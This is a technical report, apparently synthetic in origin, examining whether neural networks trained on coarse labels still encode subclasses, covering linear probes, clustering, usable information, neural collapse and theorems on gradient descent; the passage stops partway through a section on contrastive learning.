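# Whether networks trained on coarse labels still represent the subclasses inside them

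## What it means for a network to represent a subclass

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs a category. People train it on labelled examples and choose how fine the labels are. For example, a set of pet photographs may be labelled only "dog" and "cat", although the dogs are poodles and beagles and the cats are Siamese and Persians. "Dog" and "cat" are then the coarse labels, or superclasses, and the breeds are the fine labels, or subclasses. Training on the coarse labels penalises the network for mistaking a dog for a cat, but not for treating a poodle exactly like a beagle. The network might still separate the breeds internally. If it doesn't, it has to learn the difference from scratch when someone later wants to treat poodles and beagles differently.

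In an image classifier, the layers before the last one turn each picture into a list of numbers, called its features or representation. ResNet-18, a common image network, produces 512 of them. The last layer, called the head, computes a score for each coarse class as a weighted sum of the features, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The head receives only the features, so two pictures with identical features get identical outputs.

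Suppose a network has only two features, u and v, where u is +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat, and the head puts all its weight on u. The network labels every picture correctly whatever v contains. Someone who says it "represents" the breeds might mean that the features contain the information, that a linear classifier can recover it, that the breeds form clusters, or that the head uses the distinction. These are different claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

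### Present in the features

If v is 0 for every picture, the features contain no information about the breed. Suppose instead that v is a number between 0 and 1 that looks random, except that its third decimal digit is even for poodles and odd for beagles. Anyone who knows this rule can recover the breed from the features without error, even though the head does not use it.

Presence in this sense is a weak requirement. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model gives different prompts different features at the last token, with probability one over its random starting weights, and that this remains true after any finite number of training steps. In billions of comparisons on six models, the researchers also found no two prompts with the same features. The proof assumes smooth activation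 functions, so it does not cover every image classifier. But if a network gives every input different features, those features contain everything about the input, so it means very little to say that they contain the breed.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make the point with an intercepted message in cipher. In classical information theory the ciphertext holds as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, although no one without the key can use it. Their remedy is to fix a family of predictors and measure how much the features help the best predictor in that family:

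usable information = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here Y is the label, Z is the features, and the two H terms are the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach without the features and with them. If the family includes every possible function, the measure equals classical mutual information. If it includes only linear classifiers, the measure captures linear readability, which is what most experiments on subclasses test.

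### Readable by a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier fitted to the features of a trained network. To probe for breed, a researcher freezes the network, runs pictures of known breed through it, and trains the classifier to predict breed from the resulting features. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on pictures it was not trained on. With two equally common breeds, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

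Suppose v runs evenly from −1 to 1, with poodles above zero and beagles below. A probe that checks the sign of v gets every breed right, and the head, with no weight on v, outputs exactly what it did before. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, states the general construction. Take any network with features h(x) and head c, append any further quantity q(x) to the features, and let the new head skip it:

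new features = (h(x), q(x)), new head: c(u, v) = c(u)

The predictions and the loss stay the same on every input, while the features may now hold the breed, the brightness of the photograph or anything else that is appended. Finding out what the features hold therefore requires examining them directly, since the outputs can't reveal it however many pictures one tries.

A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. In the example with the third decimal digit, no linear probe gets beyond about 50.1% on the dogs, although the breed is fully encoded. A probe can also fail because it was trained on too few labelled pictures or its training went badly. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers often take poor accuracy to mean that a property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability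 research, lists that inference among the inappropriate uses of probing.

A more powerful, nonlinear probe might find a breed that a linear probe misses, but it may also compute the breed itself rather than find it in the network's features. The raw pixels contain the breed too, and a large enough probe trained on them is simply a breed classifier. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend simple probes with two baselines, a probe on random representations and a control task in which the probe learns randomly assigned labels. The gap between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones shows how much of its success comes from the features. A linear probe's failure therefore shows only that this kind of classifier, with this much data, could not find the breed.

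### Clusters

Clustering looks for groups without using fine labels. The usual method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each picture to the nearest centre in feature space, moves each centre to the average of its pictures, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. To look for subclasses, a researcher runs k-means separately within each coarse class, then compares the groups with the true breeds.

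If all poodles sit close to v = +1 and all beagles close to v = −1, k-means easily separates the two breeds, yet the head's output can still be independent of v. Something similar happens in practice. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, merged the classes into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained networks on the merged labels. The features formed five tight groups, but each group consisted of two smaller ones that matched the original classes, even though the five-way task did not require the networks to separate them.

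Readable features need not form clusters, though. In the case where v runs evenly from −1 to 1, we could add a third feature, brightness, that runs from −10 to 10. A linear probe would still read the breed perfectly, but k-means, set to find two groups of dogs, would divide the bright photographs from the dark ones, because brightness accounts for nearly all the distance between pictures. Subclasses can also form clusters that a linear probe can't separate. If the beagles form a tight knot inside a ring of poodles, the two groups are easy to see in a plot, but no straight line separates them.

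A distinction can affect a network's output without showing up as clusters. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. It got both right on all new inputs, and its final layer read both linearly from the same features. But the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in those features, and the hard one for about 5%. Along the main directions of variation, the inputs clustered by the easy property and the hard one left no clear trace, so a clustering method could miss it.

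### Used by the head

At the last layer, it is easy to define what it means for the network to use a difference between subclasses. Let w be the head's dog weights minus its cat weights. The average poodle and the average beagle then differ in dog-minus-cat score by w · (mean poodle features − mean beagle features). If this is zero, the head treats the two breeds alike on average, however far apart their features are. Amnesic probing is a more general test that removes the direction a probe found from the features and checks whether the outputs change. A change is evidence that the network uses the information, but no change is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may also hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

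Networks can carry information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained language networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help. A small nonlinear probe then recovered tense from the features of one such network with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. For a comparable network trained on mixed tenses, accuracy was 82.9%. Much of this accuracy depended on the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. In a further comparison, starting from random vectors instead cut accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%. Similarly, if a dog-and-cat network starts from weights trained on a richer task, a probe's success at recovering breed may be due more to that earlier training than to the coarse labels.

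A network may also use a distinction early and drop it before the head. In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) trained small networks to find the dominant colour of a red and green checkerboard and then point left or right, towards the target of that colour. The networks needed the colour to work out the direction, but the last layer of the smallest network held one full bit of usable information about direction and roughly none about colour. A pet classifier could likewise use the shape of a beagle's ears in its middle layers and pass only "dog" to the head.

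Some philosophers would reserve the word "represent" for information that a system uses. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: a state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in that behaviour. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink for someone who only navigates by it. Much the same is true of a breed coordinate that the head ignores. Machine-learning papers use the word more loosely, usually for features that a probe can read or a clustering method can find. This report mostly follows the looser use and states which sense is meant where it matters.

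### What a coarse task requires

Which of these should one expect from training on coarse labels? A second paper, Sevetlidis's *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (2026), gives a way to work out what the task itself requires. It starts from the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. For each input there is an output with the lowest expected loss. Put all inputs with the same best output into one group. This grouping is the Bayes quotient. A representation is sufficient if some head could produce the best output from it for essentially every input, which means that it never merges inputs from different groups. It is minimal if it is sufficient and holds nothing beyond the group. (With ties for the best output the rule is laxer: inputs may merge as long as they share one best output.)

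The groups depend on the loss. Zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, requires only the most likely class. Log loss, which classifiers usually train on, is more demanding, because its best output is the exact probability of each class. Write η for the true chance that a given picture carries the label "dog", and p for the probability that the network reports. The expected log loss is

−η log p − (1 − η) log(1 − p)

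and it is lowest at p = η. One might therefore expect log loss to preserve more detail than zero-one loss does.

With clean labels, the coarse task allows a network to represent subclasses but does not require it. If the picture determines the coarse label, then η is 1 for every dog, whether poodle or beagle, and 0 for every cat. The best output is the same for all dogs, so the Bayes quotient has just two groups. A representation that holds only "dog" or "cat" is therefore minimal and sufficient, even under log loss. If the representation also includes the breed, it is still sufficient, with the same best achievable loss of zero, but it is no longer minimal.

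This result concerns the best possible outcome over the whole population of pictures. It doesn't cover how training gets there, and a softmax head with finite weights can only approach a probability of 1. The loss at its optimum is the same for all sufficient representations, but the architecture, the starting weights and the training procedure may favour some over others.

### When the subclasses differ in certainty

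The one exception arises when a picture does not determine its coarse label. Suppose that careless annotators label 95% of the poodle pictures "dog" but only 75% of the beagle pictures, and that nothing in a picture shows whether its label is wrong. "Dog" remains the best guess for both breeds, so merging them does not increase zero-one loss. Under log loss, however, the best predicted probability of "dog" is 0.95 for poodles and 0.75 for beagles. If the features merge equal numbers of poodles and beagles, the head's best output is 0.85 for all of them, which gives an average loss of 0.423 on these pictures. If the features keep the breeds apart, the loss falls to 0.380.

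*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that expected log loss is, in general, the sum of three terms: calibration error, the information about the label lost when the score merges different inputs, and the uncertainty that remains even when the whole input is known. In the example, the reported 0.85 is perfectly calibrated, since 85% of those pictures are labelled "dog". The excess loss of 0.042 therefore comes entirely from merging, and a calibration check would miss it. Merging inputs increases the loss unless they all have the same true probability. In Sevetlidis's synthetic example, which has five levels of certainty per class, merging the levels raises the loss from 0.5038 to 0.5623.

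Log loss here rewards features that predict the label probability, and breed matters only as far as it helps predict that probability. A third breed that annotators also labelled correctly 75% of the time could share the beagles' features without raising the loss. If blur rather than breed made the labels uncertain, the loss would reward features that track blur. Noisy labels can therefore preserve part of the difference between subclasses, and in that case the head uses the part that remains. With clean labels, features that hold only the class can achieve the same loss as features that hold every breed. The best-known reason to expect training to end with features that hold little more than the class is neural collapse, the tendency of inputs with the same label to get nearly identical features late in training.

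## Why neural collapse predicts that subclasses are erased

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers and continued long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. The networks came from three common families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet). The images came from seven standard datasets, ranging from the handwritten digits of MNIST to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Training accuracy can't rise above 100%, but the loss keeps falling as the network becomes more confident. During this late stage, the terminal phase of training, the last-layer features and the head settled into a simple geometric pattern. Papyan and colleagues named the pattern neural collapse and described it with four properties:

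- NC1: the features of training inputs with the same label converge on their class mean.
- NC2: the class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and spread out at the widest equal angles possible. With two classes they sit opposite each other, with three they form an equilateral triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means is −1/(C − 1).
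- NC3: the head's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- NC4: the head's choice comes to match a simple rule, which is to pick the class with the nearest mean.

Under NC1, the features of every dog converge on one point, so they hold no information about breed. NC3 also confines the head's weights to the directions in which the class means differ, so differences between breeds that are orthogonal to those directions don't affect the head's output.

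Formally, NC1 says that Σ_W, the covariance of the features around their class means, goes to zero. To track this during training, Papyan and colleagues plotted a ratio:

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their common centre, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and † marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. For each main direction in which the class means vary, the formula divides the within-class variance by the variance of the means. It then adds up the results and divides by C. The formula treats the spread between classes as signal and the spread within them as noise, as in statistical estimates of how often a classifier will err. The ratio fell throughout training, even well after the training error had reached zero.

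### Why merging is optimal when features are free

A head can label every dog correctly without any merging, so the collapse needs an explanation. Most theoretical work uses the unconstrained features model. A real network computes its features from pixels, and its weights limit which features it can produce. The model drops this link and treats the feature vector of each training input as a free variable, as if the earlier layers could produce any features at all. Massion, Makhlouf and Massart (2026), in *The role of class encoding in neural collapse*, state the problem for squared error. With a general loss ℓ, training minimises

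Σᵢ [ ℓ(W hᵢ + b, yᵢ) + (λ/2) ‖hᵢ‖² ] + penalties on W and b

where hᵢ is the feature vector of input i, yᵢ is its coarse label, W and b are the weights and biases of the head, and λ sets the price of long feature vectors.

The proof that merging is optimal takes only a few lines. Massion and colleagues give it for squared error, but it works for any convex loss, including log loss. Take the n dogs in the training set and let h̄ be the average of their features. Now replace every dog's features with h̄ and leave the head alone. All the dogs share a label and the loss is convex, so the loss at the average is no greater than the average of the losses:

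Σᵢ ℓ(W hᵢ + b, dog) ≥ n ℓ(W h̄ + b, dog)

The penalty on the features falls as well, because

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖² = n ‖h̄‖² + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

and the replacement removes the last term. The objective therefore drops by at least (λ/2) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − h̄‖², which is positive unless all the dogs already had the same features. In any optimal solution, then, they do.

For example, suppose a poodle has features (1, 0.5), a beagle has (1, −0.5), and the head uses only the first number. Changing both to (1, 0) leaves the loss unchanged and reduces the penalty on feature size, because each squared length falls from 1.25 to 1.

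The objective includes neither the breed nor the images, so the model makes the same prediction for a class of dogs as for a class that is half dogs and half airplanes. Yang and colleagues point out that collapse should then depend only on the labels. They cite as support an experiment by Zhu, Ding and others (2021), who trained networks on random labels.

But this result depends on the feature penalty. Xu and Liu (2023), in *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, prove that without it, and with more features than classes, the within-class variation can be arbitrarily large without changing the loss. In the example, the poodle could move to (1, 500) and the head would output the same score. People who train classifiers rarely penalise the features directly. They use weight decay, which penalises large weights in every layer, and the feature penalty stands in for its effect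 on the earlier layers.

The model's objective also includes the benefit of merging subclasses but not the difficulty. A real network applies the same weights to every picture, so it can map all poodles and beagles to one point only if those weights cancel every visible difference between them.

Models that restore some of the link between features and input predict a weaker collapse. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) keeps the free features close to a given starting set, which can stand for the output of an earlier layer. It proves that within-class variability is lower than in the starting set, though not necessarily zero. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) uses actual input data that is easy to separate, and shows that the features of each class line up along a single direction but can differ in length. Images of poodles could therefore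 still have longer feature vectors than images of beagles, unless a normalisation layer makes all the lengths equal.

### A small NC1 with readable subclasses

Exact collapse would erase the subclasses, but finite training only makes NC1 small, and subclasses can still be perfectly readable when NC1 is tiny.

Suppose a dog-and-cat network has two features. The mean of the dogs lies at +1 on the first axis and the mean of the cats at −1. Each class has two equally common subclasses, centred at +0.01 and −0.01 on the second axis. Around these centres the features vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.002 on both axes. The covariance matrices are then

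Σ_B = diag(1, 0)

Σ_W = diag(0.000004, 0.000104)

The first entry of Σ_W is the variance of the noise, 0.002². The second is that variance plus 0.01², the variance due to the subclasses. The pseudo-inverse of Σ_B is again diag(1, 0), so the second entry doesn't affect NC1, which is ½ × 0.000004 = 0.000002. By this measure the network has collapsed almost completely, but a line along the first axis still separates the subclasses, and each centre is five standard deviations of the noise away from it. If the noise is Gaussian, a probe that uses this line misclassifies about three inputs in ten million.

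The subclasses are only 0.02 apart, but a linear probe can compensate by putting a large weight on the second axis. Xu and Liu note that the best loss a linear probe can reach stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of the features, so shrinking an axis a hundredfold does not affect it. How well the probe can separate the subclasses therefore depends on the distance between them relative to the noise around them, though a penalty on the probe's weights or low-precision arithmetic could still make very small differences hard to use.

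NC1 does not measure that distance, because the pseudo-inverse discards all variation at right angles to the class means. If the subclass centres move to ±10, the two breeds of dog are ten times as far apart as the average dog and the average cat, but NC1 is still 0.000002. NC1 is also 0.000002 if the centres stay at ±0.01 and the noise on the second axis rises to 0.02, although each centre is then only half a standard deviation from the line and the best probe gets about 69% of the inputs right.

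NC1 covers fewer feature directions when the labels are coarser, because the means of C classes differ along at most C − 1 directions. In a ResNet-18 trained only to separate dogs from cats, NC1 covers one of the 512 feature directions.

Measurements on real networks suggest that the ignored directions matter. Xu and Liu trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and found that within-class variation along the directions of the class means shrank steadily during training, while variation at right angles to them kept growing. They conclude that Σ_W may not go to zero in real training. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, found a similar split in networks trained without labels, where variation along the lines between class means collapsed during training even when the total variation within classes remained large.

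Neither finding shows that the remaining variation follows subclasses, since it could reflect lighting or background instead. In Yang and colleagues' merged CIFAR-10 experiment, however, the variation did follow subclasses, even after collapse.

### How far collapse goes in practice

The degree of collapse varies widely between datasets. In *Reducing Class-wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) read NC1 values off the original plots and find that it ends up around 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. They also put the typical distance of a feature vector from its class mean at about 0.00075 times the length of that mean on MNIST and 0.33 times on ImageNet, so the ImageNet features have barely collapsed. Even on MNIST, NC1 is about fifty times the value in the worked example.

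Part of a high NC1 on ImageNet may come from the formula. Xu and Liu found directions in which the 1,000 class means barely differed, with a variance as low as about 0.002. NC1 divides by these variances, so small values inflate it. The distances reported by Zhu and colleagues do not have this problem and also show a large gap between the two datasets.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task and to ordinary training practice. Many people stop training when accuracy on held-out data stops improving, before the terminal phase is over. They also augment the data with changes such as random crops and flips, which adds variation within each class. Papyan and colleagues used no augmentation and trained for 300 to 350 passes through the data. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) also lists heavy augmentation among the conditions that make collapse less likely, and describes weight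 decay as apparently necessary for a clear collapse.

Difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on four datasets, using squared error and very little weight decay. These are their values of NC1 in the last hidden layer, averaged over ten runs:

| Dataset | NC1 before training | NC1 late in training |
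|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.25 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.85 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10 | 21.3 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48.1 | 0.0013 |

CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small photographs, ended with the lowest value even though it is much harder than MNIST. It had only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for MNIST, and a network can fit a small training set more tightly.

The same experiment suggests one way a network might really lose subclasses. Late in training, 24–56% of the units in the last hidden layer, depending on the dataset, output zero for every training image of a given class, compared with 14–21% before training. A unit that outputs zero for every dog can't help separate poodles from beagles, so any difference between the breeds has to be in the remaining units.

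Some networks never reach the terminal phase. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, point out that a network trained for less than one pass through its data will not show collapse on the training set, because it never fits that set closely. People often train models this way on very large collections of internet text or images. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse on four standard benchmarks, using image and text classifiers trained for the usual number of steps.

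Collapse is also weaker in the earlier layers. In a small experiment on MNIST, Hui and colleagues found that the last hidden layer collapsed first and most, while the first hidden layer collapsed least. A distinction that has nearly vanished from the last layer may therefore still be easy to decode from earlier layers.

### Whether collapse extends to new inputs

All of these measurements use the training images, but anyone who later wants to separate poodles from beagles will do so on new images. Researchers disagree about whether collapse extends to new images.

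Hui and colleagues argue that collapse does not carry over to new data. They define two kinds of collapse on new data, each of which must hold for every training set size as training time goes to infinity. In strong test collapse, every new input lands on the mean of its correct class. This is hardly possible, since a network trained on just ten examples could then classify new inputs as accurately as the data permit. In weak test collapse, every new input lands on one of C points, though perhaps the wrong one.

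Even weak collapse would erase the subclasses. Suppose ten kinds of image are grouped into two superclasses of five, and a network is trained on the two superclass labels. If every new image lands on one of two points, a classifier that uses these features can name only one kind of image for each point, so it can get at most 20% right on the original ten-way task.

To see whether this happens, they trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on five image datasets until the training loss was close to zero. They then computed the ratio of the total variance within classes to the variance between class means, which does include variation at right angles to the means. The ratio usually fell close to zero on the training images, although it stayed noticeably higher in some cases. It did not become negligible on the test images in any setting. They conclude that neural collapse mainly concerns how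 networks fit their training data.

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had come to the opposite conclusion. For each pair of classes they add the two within-class variances and divide by twice the squared distance between the class means. They prove that, with high probability,

V_new ≤ (V_train + B)(1 + A)²

where V_train and V_new are this quantity on the training images and on the whole population of images. A and B shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class, provided that the class means stay apart. In their experiments, with 5 to 60 classes from several datasets, the quantity fell during training on test images as well. It also fell on images from classes the networks had never seen, though it mostly stayed larger there.

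The two results are compatible because the two groups define collapse differently. Galanti and colleagues show that variation on new inputs shrinks and approaches its value on the training data as the training set grows. Hui and colleagues find that this variation does not vanish when the training set has a fixed size. With larger training sets, they also found less variation on test images, as the bound would suggest, but more on the training images, at least within the training time they used. The tight collapse produced by a small training set therefore does not carry over to new images.

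Later work fits this reading. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) also proves that within-class variance on the training data differs from that in the population by at most order 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. *Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) shows that for well-separated classes, training leads both to approximate collapse and to a test error that vanishes as the training set grows. That second result concerns accuracy on the trained labels, and in general collapse on the training set does not guarantee even high accuracy on those labels. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the subject, compares networks that all collapsed on their training data but differed in test accuracy.

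Subclasses may survive whichever side of this dispute is right. If Hui and colleagues are right, the representations of new dogs remain scattered, and the scatter may or may not follow breed. If the variation on new inputs does become very small, the breeds may still be readable, as in the worked example. Galanti and colleagues' measure there is 0.000027 for dogs against cats, an almost complete collapse, and 0.02 for the two breeds of dog, which is still a clean separation. Computing the value for the breeds requires fine labels, and predicting it requires a theory that includes the pictures, which the unconstrained features model leaves out.

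## Proofs about when gradient descent keeps or loses subclass features

A theory that accounts for the pictures has to specify how poodles and beagles differ and then follow the network's weights through training. Four sets of theorems do this for very small networks. In most of them, the network learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the changes. The theorems reach different conclusions about the subclasses, mostly because they differ in a few assumptions.

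### Two networks with the same output

Suppose that poodles lie around a point μ₁ in the space of inputs and beagles around a point μ₂, and that μ₁ and μ₂ are at right angles and have length 1. A neuron multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and applies an activation function. The usual one, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A neuron with weights μ₁ + μ₂ responds equally to both breeds:

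(μ₁ + μ₂) · μ₁ = 1 and (μ₁ + μ₂) · μ₂ = 1

Two neurons with weights μ₁ and μ₂ distinguish the breeds, because they output (1, 0) for a typical poodle and (0, 1) for a typical beagle. If the head sums whatever neurons there are, it outputs 1 in every case. The loss is therefore the same, but only the specialised neurons keep the breed in the features.

A preference for small weights breaks the tie in favour of the averaging network. If both networks have two neurons, each neuron in the averaging network can have the weights (μ₁ + μ₂)/2. Its squared weights then sum to 1, compared with 2 for the specialised network. If training also adjusts the head, and the head's weights count too, the lowest possible totals are about 2.8 for the averaging network and 4 for the specialised one.

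### Clusters that stay apart early in training

Yang and colleagues prove that clusters with the same label can stay apart, at least for a while. Each input is one of four cluster centres in d dimensions plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation κ in every coordinate. The centres are orthogonal vectors of length τ. Clusters 1 and 2 are labelled +1, and clusters 3 and 4 are labelled −1. The network has one hidden layer, whose outputs are the features, and a fixed head that adds them up. The activation function is z³/3 for z between −1 and 1 and linear outside that range.

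The theorem uses the unhinged loss, −y f(x)/2, where y is the label and f(x) is the network's output. Its slope stays the same however confident the network becomes, so it has no minimum. The theorem therefore assumes training stops after on the order of 1/(ηωτ³) steps, where η is the learning rate and ω is the standard deviation of the starting weights. At that point, with high probability, two training inputs from the same cluster have much closer features than two from different clusters with the same label.

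The proof follows each neuron's alignment with a cluster centre, a = w · μ, and its alignment with the noise in each training input. If the alignment with noise grew too fast, the network would memorise individual inputs and the clusters would blur. The proof rules this out up to the stopping time. For a cluster labelled +1, each step increases the alignment with the centre by about

(ητ²/8) a²

The square comes from the slope of the cubic activation, and it makes small differences in alignment grow. Suppose a neuron starts with an alignment of 0.02 with the poodle centre and 0.01 with the beagle centre. When its poodle alignment reaches 1, its beagle alignment is only about 0.02, so the neuron has become a poodle detector.

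The theorem is weaker than it may look, because the clusters are already separated in the inputs. In Yang and colleagues' example parameters, the cluster centres have length d^0.52 and the noise has a typical length of d^0.5, where d is the dimension. The proof also relies on the random starting weights aligning better with the centres than with the noise. Training therefore only has to preserve an existing separation. The separation also grows slowly with dimension. With these parameters, inputs from different clusters are farther apart than inputs from the same cluster by a factor of roughly d^0.02, which reaches 10 only when d is about 10^50.

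The early stopping time is a more serious limitation. The unhinged loss approximates log loss only while the network's outputs are small, but neural collapse happens after the network already fits its training data. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why subclass structure remained after collapse in the merged CIFAR-10 experiment.

### ReLU neurons that average the clusters

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) start from similar data but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They use k Gaussian clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other and have length √d, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every coordinate. About half of the clusters carry each label. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and a fixed head that adds the outputs of half the neurons and subtracts those of the other half. Gradient descent starts from tiny weights and minimises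 log loss. The theorem holds for every stopping time from about 1/η steps to roughly exp(√k) steps.

By then the network classifies new inputs almost perfectly, and the weights of every neuron are close to

λ Σⱼ μⱼ / ‖μⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over all clusters with that neuron's label. The factor λ is the same for all neurons and grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time. Every dog neuron thus responds to every breed of dog with a strength of about λ.

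This happens because the slope of ReLU is 1 whenever a neuron is active, however strong its alignment. Li and colleagues show that after the first training step, every neuron on the dog side is active on every training dog. Each dog then has an equally strong effect on a neuron's weights, apart from differences in the slope of the loss. Log loss evens out these differences, because inputs with lower scores have a larger effect until their scores catch up. The neuron's alignment with each cluster therefore grows by about the same amount. If two alignments started at 0.02 and 0.01 and both grew by 0.98, they would end at 1.00 and 0.99, so the initial preference would hardly matter.

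Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, had conjectured that neurons with ordinary ReLU learn the average of the subclass centres, while neurons with steeper, polynomial versions of ReLU, of degree 3 or more, learn individual centres. Li and colleagues prove the part about ordinary ReLU in a slightly different setting with a fixed head. The conjecture about steeper activations fits the behaviour of Yang and colleagues' cubic network and suggests that the choice of activation function explains much of the difference between the two theorems.

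Networks of this general kind have the capacity to represent the clusters separately. Li and colleagues construct one that assigns a neuron to each cluster and also classifies almost perfectly, but gradient descent does not find it and averages the clusters instead. In their simulations with ten clusters, averaging persisted as the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 inputs, but it did depend on small starting weights and a small learning rate.

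Li and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, merging its ten classes into two labels of five classes each. The neurons aligned about equally with all five classes under their label. However, they trained only the last two layers, on top of a ResNet-18 already trained on the ten original classes. The experiment shows that new layers can average subclasses that earlier layers separate, but it doesn't test what happens when a whole network learns from coarse labels.

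Even in the theorem's own setting, a linear probe might still tell the breeds apart despite the averaging. The theorem allows each neuron's response to differ slightly between breeds, by an amount that becomes negligible next to λ as the dimension grows. But the noise in the response also shrinks. Its standard deviation is about λ√(k/2d), and the theorem requires d to be at least of order k¹⁰. With 10 clusters and 10¹⁰ dimensions, the noise is about 0.00002λ. A difference of 0.001λ between poodles and beagles would be tiny compared with the response to dogs in general, but a probe could detect it without error. The theorem does not establish whether such a difference exists.

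### Rare features and common ones

So far, poodles and beagles have shared no features, only a label. Real dogs share features such as the shape of the muzzle, and a network might learn these and ignore those specific to each breed. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with two classes, each with k subclasses. Each image consists of many patches. Some contain a feature common to the whole class, about as many contain a feature of the subclass, and the rest contain only noise. All the features are at right angles to one another and equally strong.

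The network applies one layer of ReLU neurons to every patch and adds up the results, again with a fixed head. It learns from the coarse labels by minimising log loss with stochastic gradient descent, which uses a sample of the data at each step. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, states that every step uses fresh images, so the result does not depend on repeated training on the same images. The result holds from some step T* onwards, as long as the number of steps stays polynomial in d.

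Before training, each feature has a small group of neurons that happen to respond to it, and these groups respond about equally strongly. The common feature appears in every dog, but the poodle feature appears in only one dog in k, so during training the weights of the common-feature neurons grow about k times as fast as those of the poodle-feature neurons. Once the common-feature neurons are strong enough to classify nearly every training image, the slope of the log loss becomes very small and all the neurons' weights grow more slowly. By then the response to the common feature is of order log d, and the response to each subclass feature is at most of order (log d)/k. With 100 breeds, a common-feature response of 10 would correspond to a breed response of about 0.1.

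Hong and colleagues then test the network on hard images, which lack the common feature and contain faint traces of the other class's feature and one patch of unusually strong noise. The network makes almost no mistakes on ordinary images, but its chance of a mistake on hard images does not go to zero, however long training runs within the polynomial limit. This means the head can make little use of the subclass features.

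A linear probe could still do better than the head, because the neurons that respond to the poodle feature remain, though they end up about k times weaker than those for the common feature. On ordinary images, a probe can read even this weak response if the noise is small enough. Hong and colleagues prove that the network classifies hard images badly, which is a different claim from class collapse.

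Their training set contains only images with the common feature. They acknowledge that this exaggerates the effect, but argue that in real datasets a network may overfit before it learns rarer features. Their theorem also requires k to grow at least as fast as some power of log d, where d is the dimension, so it doesn't cover a class with only two subclasses, where each subclass feature is half as frequent as the common one.

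### A loss that allows both outcomes

Xue, Joshi and colleagues are the only one of the four groups to prove class collapse on new inputs, in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023). They also prove that the loss alone does not cause the collapse. In their example, the classes are dogs and cats, and each class has a fluffy and a sleek subclass. One axis of the input holds the class, another holds the fluffiness, and others hold irrelevant features such as a grass or forest background. Each input also has noise of size σ on one randomly chosen axis. The training set contains several versions of each image, with the same features but different noise.

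The network is linear and has at least three outputs, f(x) = Wx + b, which serve as its features. Training minimises a version of the supervised contrastive loss:

−2 · average of f(x) · f(x⁺) + average of (f(x) · f(x⁻))²

Here x and x⁺ have the same class label, while x and x⁻ are any two training inputs. The first term pulls the features of a class together, and the second keeps all the features from becoming large and similar. Every minimiser of this loss gives identical features to all training inputs with the same label, so collapse is complete on the training set.

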